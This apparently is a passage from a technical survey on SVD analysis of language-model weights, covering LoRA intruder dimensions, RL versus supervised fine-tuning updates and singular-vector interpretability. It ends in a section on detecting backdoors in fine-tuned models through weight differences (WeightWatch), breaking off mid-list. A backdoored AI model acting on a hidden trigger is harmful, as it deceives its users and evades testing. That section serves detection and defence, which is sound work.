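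The original singular vectors of a square matrix span the whole space, but a new vector can still have a low overlap with every one of them if it has a small component along each. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a largest overlap of about 0.06. The test can also flag a vector that isn't new in any useful sense. An equal mixture of five old singular vectors has an overlap of 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder at a cut-off of 0.5.

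In LLaMA 2 7B models fine-tuned on code or maths, LoRA at ranks up to 256 put intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of many matrices. A maths model trained at rank 2,048 had none. Full fine-tuning produced almost none in any model, so mixing between pretrained singular vectors can't explain most of LoRA's intruders. The intruders' singular values grew during training.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that models with more intruders tended to forget more, as measured by higher loss on the original training text or lower scores on unrelated tests. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 across training runs and stages. But longer training and higher learning rates increase both, so they would probably be correlated even if intruders did no harm.

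The researchers therefore shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix and tested the model again. In a LLaMA 2 model fine-tuned on maths with rank 256, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. As a control, they shrank original singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting increased.

This is causal evidence that the intruders contribute to forgetting, but it doesn't show that their unusual directions are the reason. Shrinking an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning, while shrinking an original direction moves the model further from where it started. A better control would shrink an equally large part of the update that did not produce an intruder.

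LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most single-task experiments. But it forgot more when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell fastest in the low-rank models, which had the most of them.

### How strong must an update be?

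Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict when an intruder will appear. Their law comes from the detection threshold for a signal in noise. That derivation needs the signal's directions to be unrelated to the singular vectors of the other matrix, but it doesn't need the other matrix to be noise. We can therefore replace the noise spectrum with the measured singular values σᵢ of a trained matrix. Let φ(z) be the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²), and let c be the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side. A rank-one update of strength θ then produces a new singular value z that satisfies

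θ² φ(z) [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z] = 1

For a square matrix, c is 1 and this reduces to θφ(z) = 1, the same condition as for noise. Since φ falls as z rises, a stronger update produces a larger singular value. The weakest update that gets above the existing spectrum is the θ that solves the equation at its upper edge. Call this value θ̄. The strongest piece of a LoRA update has strength (α/r)σ₁(BA), where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, so the update reaches the threshold when we multiply it by

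s* = θ̄ / [(α/r)σ₁(BA)]

If s* is below 1, the finished adapter is already past the threshold. We can compute θ̄ before training, but s* also depends on how strong the trained update turns out to be.

Xie and Alanwar evaluate the formula slightly above the largest singular value, because at that value φ is infinite and the threshold would be zero. In five of their base models, moving the evaluation point from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4.

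The choice of edge matters more. Suppose a square matrix has a noise-like bulk that ends at 2 and one outlier at 5. Then θ̄ is about 4.8 just above the outlier and about 1 just above the bulk. An update of strength 2 would create a singular value of 2.5, the second largest in the matrix. Its singular vector would count as an intruder, although the calculation at the outlier predicts no intruders.

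Xie and Alanwar tested the law on 18 adapters for seven models, including a mixture-of-experts model and one without attention. They multiplied each layer's update by 25 different factors and recorded the first factor at which an intruder appeared among the ten strongest singular vectors. This gave 9,840 layer scans. The table compares the law with simpler predictions, and the last column shows how well each ranked the layers within an adapter.

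| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Law, edge at the largest singular value | 82% | 0.66 |
| Same value for every layer: the adapter's median measured threshold | 83% | None |
| Largest singular value in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| Law, geometric mean of the two edges | 98% | 0.83 |

The 82% is not very impressive, because a single constant does as well. The constant requires running the scans first, though, and it can't identify which layers are most at risk. But the main version of the law ranked layers slightly worse than the largest singular value alone did. The version in the last row is much better. Xie and Alanwar chose it after seeing their results, then tested it on six adapters that other people had trained. The best evidence for the law is that this version was within a factor of two for 99.7% of layers in that test.

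Real intruders usually appeared at a lower update strength than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Xie and Alanwar attribute about half of this bias to the fact that trained updates are not randomly placed relative to the old singular vectors. Most of the rest arises because a LoRA update has many pieces, and any of them may cross the threshold first.

The law also explains why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. In one Qwen model and one Llama model, its updates were spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction typically had less than 1% of the strength needed to become an intruder.

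### Size or threshold?

Xie and Alanwar then tried to separate the effect of crossing the threshold from the effect of the update's size. They strengthened a Mistral adapter either only in the layers predicted to be above the threshold or only in those predicted to be below it, keeping the total squared size of the added update equal. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened those below. In Qwen and Llama models, the damage differed between the two cases by a factor of only about 1.5.

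This control is better than the earlier experiment's because both changes strengthen an update. However, it compares different layers, and those above the threshold may be more sensitive for other reasons. A second experiment added artificial updates of equal size to the same matrices. Concentrated updates in random directions created intruders at the predicted strength, while updates along the leading singular vectors created none. This experiment did not measure forgetting, which could have shown whether intruders contribute to it beyond the effect of the update's size.

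In a practical test, limiting each layer of the Mistral adapter to 70% of its threshold cut the increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77. But weakening all layers equally, by the same average amount, worked about as well, and halving the learning rate worked better, cutting the increase to 1.12. For now, the law is more useful for judging how strong a fine-tune a model can take than for setting each layer separately.

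### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the spectra of models before and after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning left the leading singular values almost unchanged and barely rotated the leading singular vectors, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The fairest comparison was between two versions of Qwen3-14B that started from the same weights and reached similar maths scores. Changes were similarly small after preference training and in models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools.

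Supervised training doesn't always distort the spectrum, though. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 models on 10 to 20 billion further tokens of maths, instructions or code. This mainly changed the singular vectors and hardly moved the singular values. When they restored the original singular values in the new matrices, the models performed as well as before. These runs began with the low learning rate at which pretraining had ended, so step size may explain part of the contrast that Zhu and colleagues found. A fair test would compare updates of equal size.

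Zhu and colleagues propose a three-part mechanism. First, in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own outputs, and each step can change its output probabilities only a little. If that change is at most K and the curvature along the update is at least μ, the step can be no longer than about √(2K/μ). Second, the geometry of the trained model directs these small steps away from principal directions, where the loss curves sharply. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes.

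If the largest singular value of an update is d, no singular value of the weight matrix can change by more than d. The top k singular vectors, as a group, rotate by an angle whose sine is at most d divided by the gap between singular values k and k + 1. These bounds hold for any small update, whichever method produced it, but they don't show that an update avoids principal directions. For example, adding a little of the matrix's strongest rank-one piece rotates no singular vectors, yet this update lies entirely along a principal direction.

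### Which weights appear to change?

The evidence for avoidance comes from individual matrix entries. Zhu and colleagues built a low-rank approximation of each original matrix and called the weights at the positions of its largest entries "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and weights close to zero more often.

Rounding complicates this result. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Near 0.016, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00002 is rounded away. Near 0.001, they are 0.0000076 apart, so the same change still registers. Between 36% and 92% of stored weights looked unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues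 raised the learning rate.

There are two arguments that rounding only amplifies a real preference. The training software keeps its running calculations in higher precision, and separate runs change many of the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, the overlap between runs was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. But runs from the same base model share the same large weights, where rounding hides the most changes, so some extra overlap would occur even without a real preference. Comparing principal weights with other weights of equal size would be more convincing.

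The rotation test changed the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing what the model computes. The value and output matrices were rotated in both layers, and the attention heads were also reordered in one. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere.

This shows that the pattern of changed entries depends on how the base model's weights are written. Zhu and colleagues regard it as causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates, but such a rotation only turns the principal directions and doesn't remove them. Reordering the heads also moves weights to new positions, which would reduce the overlap even if training changed each head in the same way. Undoing the rotation and comparing the directions of the two updates would test the claim about principal directions more directly.

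Zhu and colleagues provide better support with a training experiment. Reinforcement learning progressed more slowly when they trained only the principal weights than with any other selection they tried. Training only about 70% of the weights, chosen because they were small or not principal, worked nearly as well as training all of them.

They also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts B and A from the leading singular vectors of W₀. In reinforcement learning it was no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed. This fits their theory, but *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* suggests another explanation. It argues that starting from singular vectors helps mainly because it makes the updates larger, and larger updates could cause the collapse whatever their direction.

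### Rewiring existing directions

A 2026 study seems to contradict the idea that reinforcement learning avoids principal directions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, conclude that the useful part of its updates lies largely in the spectral space of the base model. They keep the strongest pieces of an update ΔW, giving ΔWₖ, and project these onto the singular vectors of W₀ = UΣVᵀ:

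M = UᵀΔWₖV  and  W = U(Σ + M)Vᵀ

A diagonal entry of M changes the strength of an existing piece. An off-diagonal entry connects the input direction of one piece to the output direction of another, which the researchers call rewiring. They tested parts of this edit on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 30 competition maths problems:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.7% |
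| After reinforcement learning | 40.3% |
| 1% of the update's rank, projected | 40.2% |
| Same, off-diagonal entries of M only | 38.5% |
| Same, diagonal entries only | 30.7% |
| Random projection | 36.7% |

Most of the gain from fine-tuning comes from rewiring the connections between singular directions, which can leave the spectrum nearly unchanged. For example, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1 changes its singular values only to 5.0025 and 0.9975, whereas adding 0.1 to a diagonal entry changes one singular value by the full 0.1.

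Whether the two studies conflict depends on which singular vectors U and V contain. If they contained only the leading ones, the useful update would lie in the directions that Zhu and colleagues say reinforcement learning avoids. The other paper's description of its algorithm refers to the leading vectors, but its definition of the subspace includes all of them. The reported size of M suggests that U and V contain all the vectors. With only the top 1% on each side, M would have fewer than 50,000 entries across the whole 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the paper reports 9 million.

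On that reading, there is no conflict, because an update can avoid the leading directions and still lie within the full set, which also contains the weak directions. For a square matrix of full rank, the full set spans the whole space, so the projection leaves the update unchanged. It removes part of the update only when the matrix is rectangular. In this model, the gate matrix has 8,960 outputs and 1,536 inputs, so W₀ can produce outputs in only 1,536 dimensions. The projection keeps the part of the update within those dimensions, which for a random update would be 17% of its squared size.

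The finding is therefore narrower than "reasoning lies in the principal directions", and it rests partly on small differences. Keeping the same 1% of the update without projecting it gave similar average accuracy. With 256 attempts per problem, the projected model solved 26 of the 30 problems and the fully trained model solved 25. Projection helped more when a maths model was merged with a coding model, where the maths score was 43.4% with projection and 36.3% without it. But both maths scores for the unprojected version also appear in another table for a different merging method, so this comparison needs checking.

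The projection also doesn't always preserve the gains. For a model trained with over 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the projected update reached about 43% accuracy, compared with about 52% for the full update. The method also worked less well for coding when the base model had no earlier fine-tuning on code. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that it works better when training reorganises abilities the model already has than when the model has to learn something new.

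### The strong and weak parts of an update

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to favour preferred answers and analysed the spectrum of the updates without reference to the original singular vectors. In a small Qwen model with rank-64 adapters, the effective rank of the updates first fell, then partly recovered and levelled off. Across 12 combinations of model, data and training method, a few strong directions emerged while many weaker ones remained.

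The researchers then split two finished adapters into their 16 strongest pieces and the rest. The strong pieces alone produced most of the change in behaviour, and the weak ones produced almost none. When the researchers combined the strong pieces of one adapter with the weak pieces of the other, the model behaved more like the source of the strong pieces. The strong pieces could have had more effect only because they are larger. Scaling the weak pieces up to the same total size would show whether their directions matter less too.

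The weak directions do seem to matter during training. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues restricted learning to the strong directions, the model improved but fell short of ordinary training, especially on unfamiliar tasks. So even if truncating a finished update works well, that doesn't guarantee that restricting training to a few directions will.

### One subspace for many models?

If many tasks change a model along the same few directions, those directions could be learned once and reused. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with the same architecture tend to end up in a shared low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of their training data or starting weights. To find this subspace, they stack the corresponding weight matrices of many models, subtract an average, and use an SVD to extract the directions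 that account for most of the variation.

The study covers more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of Llama 3 8B. In most layers of the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions contained most of the variation. Adapters rebuilt from these shared directions worked well, even on tasks left out when the directions were calculated, while adapters rebuilt from the discarded directions did far worse. For five vision transformers outside the original sample, rebuilding the weights reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%.

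Shared starting weights could explain much of this similarity. All the Mistral adapters modify the same frozen model, so they begin with the same activations and their first gradients pass through the same later layers. Their updates are therefore likely to share directions. The random starting values of A could add to the similarity if different adapters used the same seed.

In fully fine-tuned models, each matrix is the same W₀ plus a small change. When the method analyses only one side of a matrix at a time, it subtracts one average per row or column, which leaves most of W₀ in place. The shared directions it finds could then be mainly those of W₀. Kaushik and colleagues offer a theory to connect a shared subspace of functions with a shared subspace of weights, but it also assumes a common starting point, and they say it doesn't prove universality.

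Matching directions are more informative in networks trained independently from scratch. Their hidden units can come in any order, so there is little reason to expect a match unless something other than the starting weights produces it. The clearest tests use nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, 20 image generators and 20 small models of 3D shapes. Using the shared subspace, the classifiers averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals, and the generated images and shapes kept their quality.

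These results are suggestive, but they come from 49 models, none of them a language model. Strong evidence for the hypothesis would require many language models trained from different random weights, and a comparison with random subspaces of the same size. The large samples mainly support the weaker claim that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights can share a small set of directions.

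## Do singular vectors correspond to concepts or computations?

Every matrix has singular vectors, whether or not they mean anything. If each singular vector of a trained matrix matched one concept or one step of a computation, researchers could learn much about how a model works from its weights. Some singular vectors do seem to match concepts, and researchers have changed the predictions of small models by editing these vectors. But SVD can also produce directions that look meaningful even though the model doesn't use them as separate units.

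### Turning a vector into a list of words

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed a simple way to interpret singular vectors. If a matrix writes to the residual stream, as a head's value-output product W_O W_V does, each of its left singular vectors u is a direction in the stream. Multiplying u by the unembedding matrix W_U, as the model does with its final vector, gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the direction would promote. For a feed-forward matrix that reads from the stream, they used the right singular vectors, which are its input directions.

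In one late attention head of GPT-2 Medium, one singular vector corresponded to words about writing, another to words about recordings, and others to words about newspapers or social media. Millidge and Black judged that 70–80% of the top 50 vectors were readable in the later layers, but few were readable in the first five. They labelled 960 feed-forward directions by hand and used GPT-3 to label many more. The two sets of labels showed different trends in readability as the singular values decrease, and GPT-3 often gave themes to meaningless lists.

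As a control, they applied the procedure to random Gaussian matrices and found no coherent lists. This shows that an arbitrary direction doesn't usually look meaningful, but not that singular vectors are more readable than other directions the same head can write to. If all 64 of a head's output directions concern publishing, random mixtures of them may look readable too, so a stricter control would rotate the head's own singular vectors at random. Readable lists can also arise without a computation. For example, the SVD of a table that counts words in documents gives readable topics because related words occur together.

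Millidge and Black also removed individual singular directions. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing a "fire" direction from one head lowered that word's probability much more than removing other directions did, while removing an "ice" direction raised it. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work. They later acknowledged that the model might use mixtures of several singular vectors, which their method can't rule out.

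Interpreting a direction by its word list also assumes that later layers don't change the direction. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested this in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, using Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns and took the SVD of each block. They then added the output directions to the residual stream and compared the actual changes in token scores with the changes predicted from the word lists. The table shows the rank correlations.

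| Layers | Feed-forward down matrix | Attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The agreement in the last layer is nearly automatic because so little computation follows it. In the early feed-forward layers, the word lists had almost no relation to the actual effects. All the directions passed the paper's test, but it required a correlation of only 0.05, and no correlation in the first six layers.

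Manvi and Tajreen also conclude that block directions capture more of a matrix's output than ordinary singular vectors do. In layer 18's attention output matrix, the average share was 38% per block direction and 10% per singular vector. This comparison is uneven because block directions can overlap, so their shares can include the same output several times. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so with the default settings of eight directions of each kind, their shares can add up to at most 100%, an average of 12.5%.

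### What SVD does to overlapping features

Researchers call a direction that a model uses to represent something a feature. Suppose a matrix detects two features, f₁ and f₂, both of length 1 and 60 degrees apart, and reports them along two perpendicular output directions, e₁ and e₂:

W = e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ

In the e₁, e₂ basis, WWᵀ has 1s on its diagonal and f₁·f₂ = 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, with eigenvectors along e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. The corresponding right singular vectors lie along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. The sum is 30 degrees from each feature, and the difference is further from both. If the features were "cat" and "dog", the SVD would return something like "pet" and "cat rather than dog". Both would give readable word lists, even though the matrix has separate outputs for cats and dogs.

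When the strengths are unequal, a singular vector can align closely with the stronger feature but not with the weaker one. If the first term is three times as strong as the second, the top singular vector is within 3 degrees of f₁. The second singular vector must be perpendicular to the top one, so it is 33 degrees from f₂.

A model can also store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works if few features are present at once, so they rarely interfere with each other. For example, three features can share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If a matrix has three outputs, each equal to the input's component along one feature's direction, its SVD has only two nonzero singular values, and they are equal. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane can then serve as the input singular vectors, so the pair that the software returns is arbitrary.

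Nearly equal singular values cause a similar problem. In a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1.01 and 1, changing both off-diagonal zeros to 0.01 rotates the singular vectors by 32 degrees. The plane they span is still well defined, so such vectors can be meaningful as a group even when they aren't individually.

The sign of each singular pair is arbitrary, but a feature may be meaningful in only one direction. The opposite direction can represent an unrelated or opposing concept, as with fire and ice. In feed-forward blocks, the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so it can break up a direction that looked like a single component.

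### The unembedding matrix

The unembedding is the easiest matrix to interpret because its outputs are token scores. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposed this matrix in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the top 30 singular vectors. One list from GPT-OSS contained software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and one from Gemma contained words spelled with the long s found in old printed books.

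The study measured success by the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the 20 tokens in each list. The mean across lists was 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma. Some similarity is guaranteed because the tokens in a list were all chosen for scoring highly along the same direction. The study doesn't compare these figures with a random baseline, and it doesn't modify the models.

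Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data contained a large volume of historical text. But rows for rarely used tokens can also end up close together because training gives them so few distinct updates, and the study finds such clusters among Qwen's unused tokens. The program also lists only the positive end of each vector, so reversing the sign would produce a completely different list. In Qwen, one vector's list changed from brackets to multilingual words after fine-tuning. The study attributes this to the fine-tuning, but a sign flip or a swap in order between vectors with nearly equal singular values could also explain it.

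The study's safety claim has a similar gap. Offensive words appeared in Qwen's lists before and after fine-tuning, so Miyashita concludes that alignment training had not removed the problem. The lists show only that the model has those tokens and groups them in some way. But fine-tuning could still make the model avoid them by changing the final vectors that the unembedding receives.

Xu (2026) intervened on singular directions in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and the results count against interpreting only the top singular vectors. In ten models (seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models), Xu replaced the final vector's component in the 5% of the unembedding matrix's directions with the smallest singular values with its average over other texts. As a baseline, Xu did the same in random subspaces and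 rescaled those changes to equal length. The changes along the weakest directions moved the token scores less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

This is possible because a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. Suppose a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass". Raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the split to 73% and 27%. The same changes to two very unlikely tokens have no visible effect. Singular values weight all tokens equally, so a direction that mainly separates likely candidates can have a small singular value. Xu found that the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

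The effect varies across texts. The weakest directions changed the probabilities more than random directions did in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that both ends of the unembedding's spectrum mainly affect frequent tokens. The two results are consistent, because frequent words are often among the leading candidates. Any ranking by strength would put the weakest directions last, as it would the small singular values of feed-forward matrices.

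### Why a head's singular vectors might match features

Millidge and Black had little success in reading query-key matrices as word lists, but these matrices have the best theoretical case for a match. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), the researchers studied the product W_QᵀW_K, which has the advantage that rewriting the two factors doesn't change it. Suppose a head should attend from one token to another only when feature x is present in the first and feature y in the second. They proved that the trained product then has rank one. If Σ is the sum of the outer products of all the features that can occur in the first token, the left singular vector is proportional to

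Σ⁻¹x

The right singular vector has the same form for y. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the left singular vector is exactly x. Otherwise it tilts away from the other features. For example, if the only possible features are x and one other 60 degrees away, the singular vector is perpendicular to the other feature and 30 degrees from x. The head's singular vector is then the best direction for detecting x, which differs from the direction that represents x.

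To test cases with many features, Franco and colleagues trained a toy model that learned the features and the head together. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all the relevant features matched singular vectors. Training had made these features nearly perpendicular, and each pair had a different target strength, which kept the singular values apart. In another experiment, they fixed the features and spread them nearly as unevenly as they estimated GPT-2's to be. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of up to 41 degrees.

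Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment in Pythia-160M and GPT-2. The score between vectors r and s is a sum over the head's singular pairs:

rᵀW_QᵀW_K s = Σ σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should supply most of the score. The tests used indirect object identification, in which the model has to supply a name such as "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". In the heads known to matter for this task, the score became concentrated in a few terms as Pythia trained. The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, which shows that the particular directions matter. Evidence from readable word lists lacks this control. Some of the largest contributions came from the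 smallest singular values.

In Pythia, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full attention score, measured relative to the other tokens. That count can exaggerate the sparsity because contributions can cancel. For example, contributions of 5, −2 and −2 sum to 1, so the first alone exceeds the total even though the other two matter.

Franco and colleagues' test shows which directions contribute to a score, but not what happens when those directions are removed, because they did not change the language models. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) used the same kind of decomposition to trace communication between heads in GPT-2. Intervening on the paths it found generally affected performance on the name task.

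### Removing and pushing individual directions

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) tests which singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for three tasks. It gives every direction in the attention and feed-forward matrices a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves a direction unchanged. For most matrices, a mask of 0 replaces that direction's input with the input from an altered prompt that has a different answer. The paper trains the masks to keep the model's predictions the same with as few active directions as possible.

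| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full → masked | Predictions matching the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 96.8% | 77% → 75% | 86% |
| Choosing a larger number | 95.2% | Not applicable | 33% |

The masked model stayed closer to the original than versions that kept the largest singular values or used a random baseline. It did well on pronouns, but its predictions often differed from the full model's on numbers. The mask is also sparse only in a relative sense, since GPT-2 Small has roughly 37,000 of these directions and keeping 9% leaves about 3,000. Training similar masks in a randomly rotated basis would show how much of the sparsity depends on the singular vectors and how much on the flexibility of the masks.

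Ahmad and colleagues then interpreted directions in one head that helps with the name task. The 7th singular direction separated names from action words, and the 28th responded to names, usually more strongly at the first mention. The top direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to later ones, which may reflect the massive activations that often occur there. They based these interpretations on which tokens activate each direction. Two of the three directions respond to names, so directions and concepts don't match one to one even in this head.

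For pronouns, they also changed the activation along a single direction, which switched the model's predictions between "he" and "she" every time. The direction can therefore control the answer, but the model may not normally use it that way. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes how such a test can mislead. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on the prompt, but later layers don't use it. They do use a second coordinate, which is always 0. The direction (1, 1) seems to track the prompt because it includes the first coordinate. If we take the activation (1, 0) and replace its component along (1, 1) with that of (−1, 0), we get (0, −1). This changes the second coordinate and therefore the output. Copying the whole activation from the other prompt would have left that coordinate at 0. The paper found a similar effect in the name task, where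 changing one direction in a feed-forward layer affected the answer but replacing the layer's entire activation did not.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, ICML 2026) applies SVD to the feed-forward layers of the GPT-2 family. It treats the input vector v of each singular pair as a detector, which responds to a pattern, and the output vector u as an effector, which the matrix writes in response. The method, called Native Network Anatomy, scores each pair by its direct contribution to the model's prediction. Xue and Andrzejak find it orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network to explain the first.

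They also emphasise that the method stays faithful to the original weights, but that doesn't favour singular vectors over other directions. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors qₖ that spans the inputs,

W = Σ (Wqₖ)qₖᵀ

so every such set splits the matrix exactly into detectors and effectors. SVD is the choice that makes the effectors perpendicular too. Whether the model computes with those particular pairs is a separate question, which neither speed nor exactness can settle. A direct contribution also leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

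### Pieces that need not be perpendicular

Parameter decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but it learns them by training, so they can overlap and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 Small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters.

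The pieces have to add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, and it is trained to mark as few pieces as possible as important. Unlike SVD, this method requires the model to still work when the pieces not marked as important are weakened or removed in any combination. Training enforces this by testing random combinations and also searching for the most damaging ones.

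The method allowed up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The pieces used average about 415 per matrix, while an SVD would give up to 768. In this model, letting pieces overlap therefore seems to matter more than allowing extra ones. Many pieces responded to recognisable patterns, such as forms of the verb "to be". Most of those in the query and key matrices spanned several attention heads.

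The table shows how well the decomposed model, without the small remainder, predicts text. The last column gives the point in pretraining at which the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

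The pieces marked as unimportant therefore still matter somewhat. A deliberate search for damaging combinations made the two models' predictions differ much more, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but these figures are a reason not to treat the pieces as a full account of the model.

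The main baseline was transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate feed-forward layers with few active units. Parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no clear advantage when the objectives matched. Comparing it with singular vectors on the same tests would show more directly what is gained by not requiring the parts to be orthogonal.

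The researchers did intervene on individual pieces. According to the *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company behind the work, one piece recognised the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers changed its output to the direction for the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. The side effects were about as small as with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning performed better overall. Predicting the result of an edit in advance is stronger evidence than a readable label, but this was one edit in a model thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

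Another option is to change the architecture so that matrix methods can describe a whole layer. A bilinear layer is a gated feed-forward block without SiLU:

W_down [ W_gate x ⊙ W_up x ]

Every term in its output is a product of two input coordinates. The output along any chosen direction is therefore xᵀBx for some symmetric matrix B, which we can compute from the weights. If B has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors qᵢ, the output is

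xᵀBx = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²

This describes the layer exactly, with no nonlinear step left over, but it applies only to models that developers train with such layers. The eigenvectors are also still perpendicular, so they can hide features in the same way as singular vectors. Suppose a layer computes x₁x₂, which is large only when two features are both present. The eigenvalues of B are 0.5 and −0.5, and the formula becomes

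x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

The eigenvectors are again the sum and difference of the two features, even though the features are perpendicular. We would have to look at the two eigenvectors together to recover the simpler description, that the layer multiplies one feature by the other.

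## Can a change in the weights reveal a hidden behaviour?

Developers publish thousands of fine-tuned models, often without the training data. Any of these models could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Ordinary testing won't reveal it unless someone happens to use the trigger. But fine-tuning must have stored the behaviour somewhere in the weights, and if the original model is public, we can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones and examine the difference.

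### Why subtract?

Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights removes most of what the model learned before fine-tuning. Suppose a base matrix looks like the square noise matrix, with singular values up to 2, and fine-tuning adds a rank-one piece of strength 0.5. This is below the detection threshold of 1, so the piece doesn't show up in the fine-tuned matrix's spectrum. The weight difference contains only the new piece, so its SVD gives the exact directions. Real fine-tuning also makes many small, scattered changes. If these look like noise a hundredth the size of the original weights, the threshold for the difference is 0.01, and the new piece is 50 times that threshold.

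A backdoor may also leave an unusually concentrated weight change. Tokens that follow the same trigger have inputs that share a component, so their rank-one contributions to the gradient can add up. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) prove this in *Watch the Weights* for the extreme case, where training on a single repeated input changes a matrix by exactly rank one.

On five backdoored models, the method caught 99% to 100% of the attacks when it used the weight difference. When it used the fine-tuned weights alone, it caught every attack on two models, fewer than half on two others and 7% on the fifth, with many more false alarms.

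### Flagging unusual inputs

The method, WeightWatch, checks whether an input pushes the model's activations unusually far along the directions that fine-tuning changed most:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in each layer's attention output and down matrices, which write to the residual stream.
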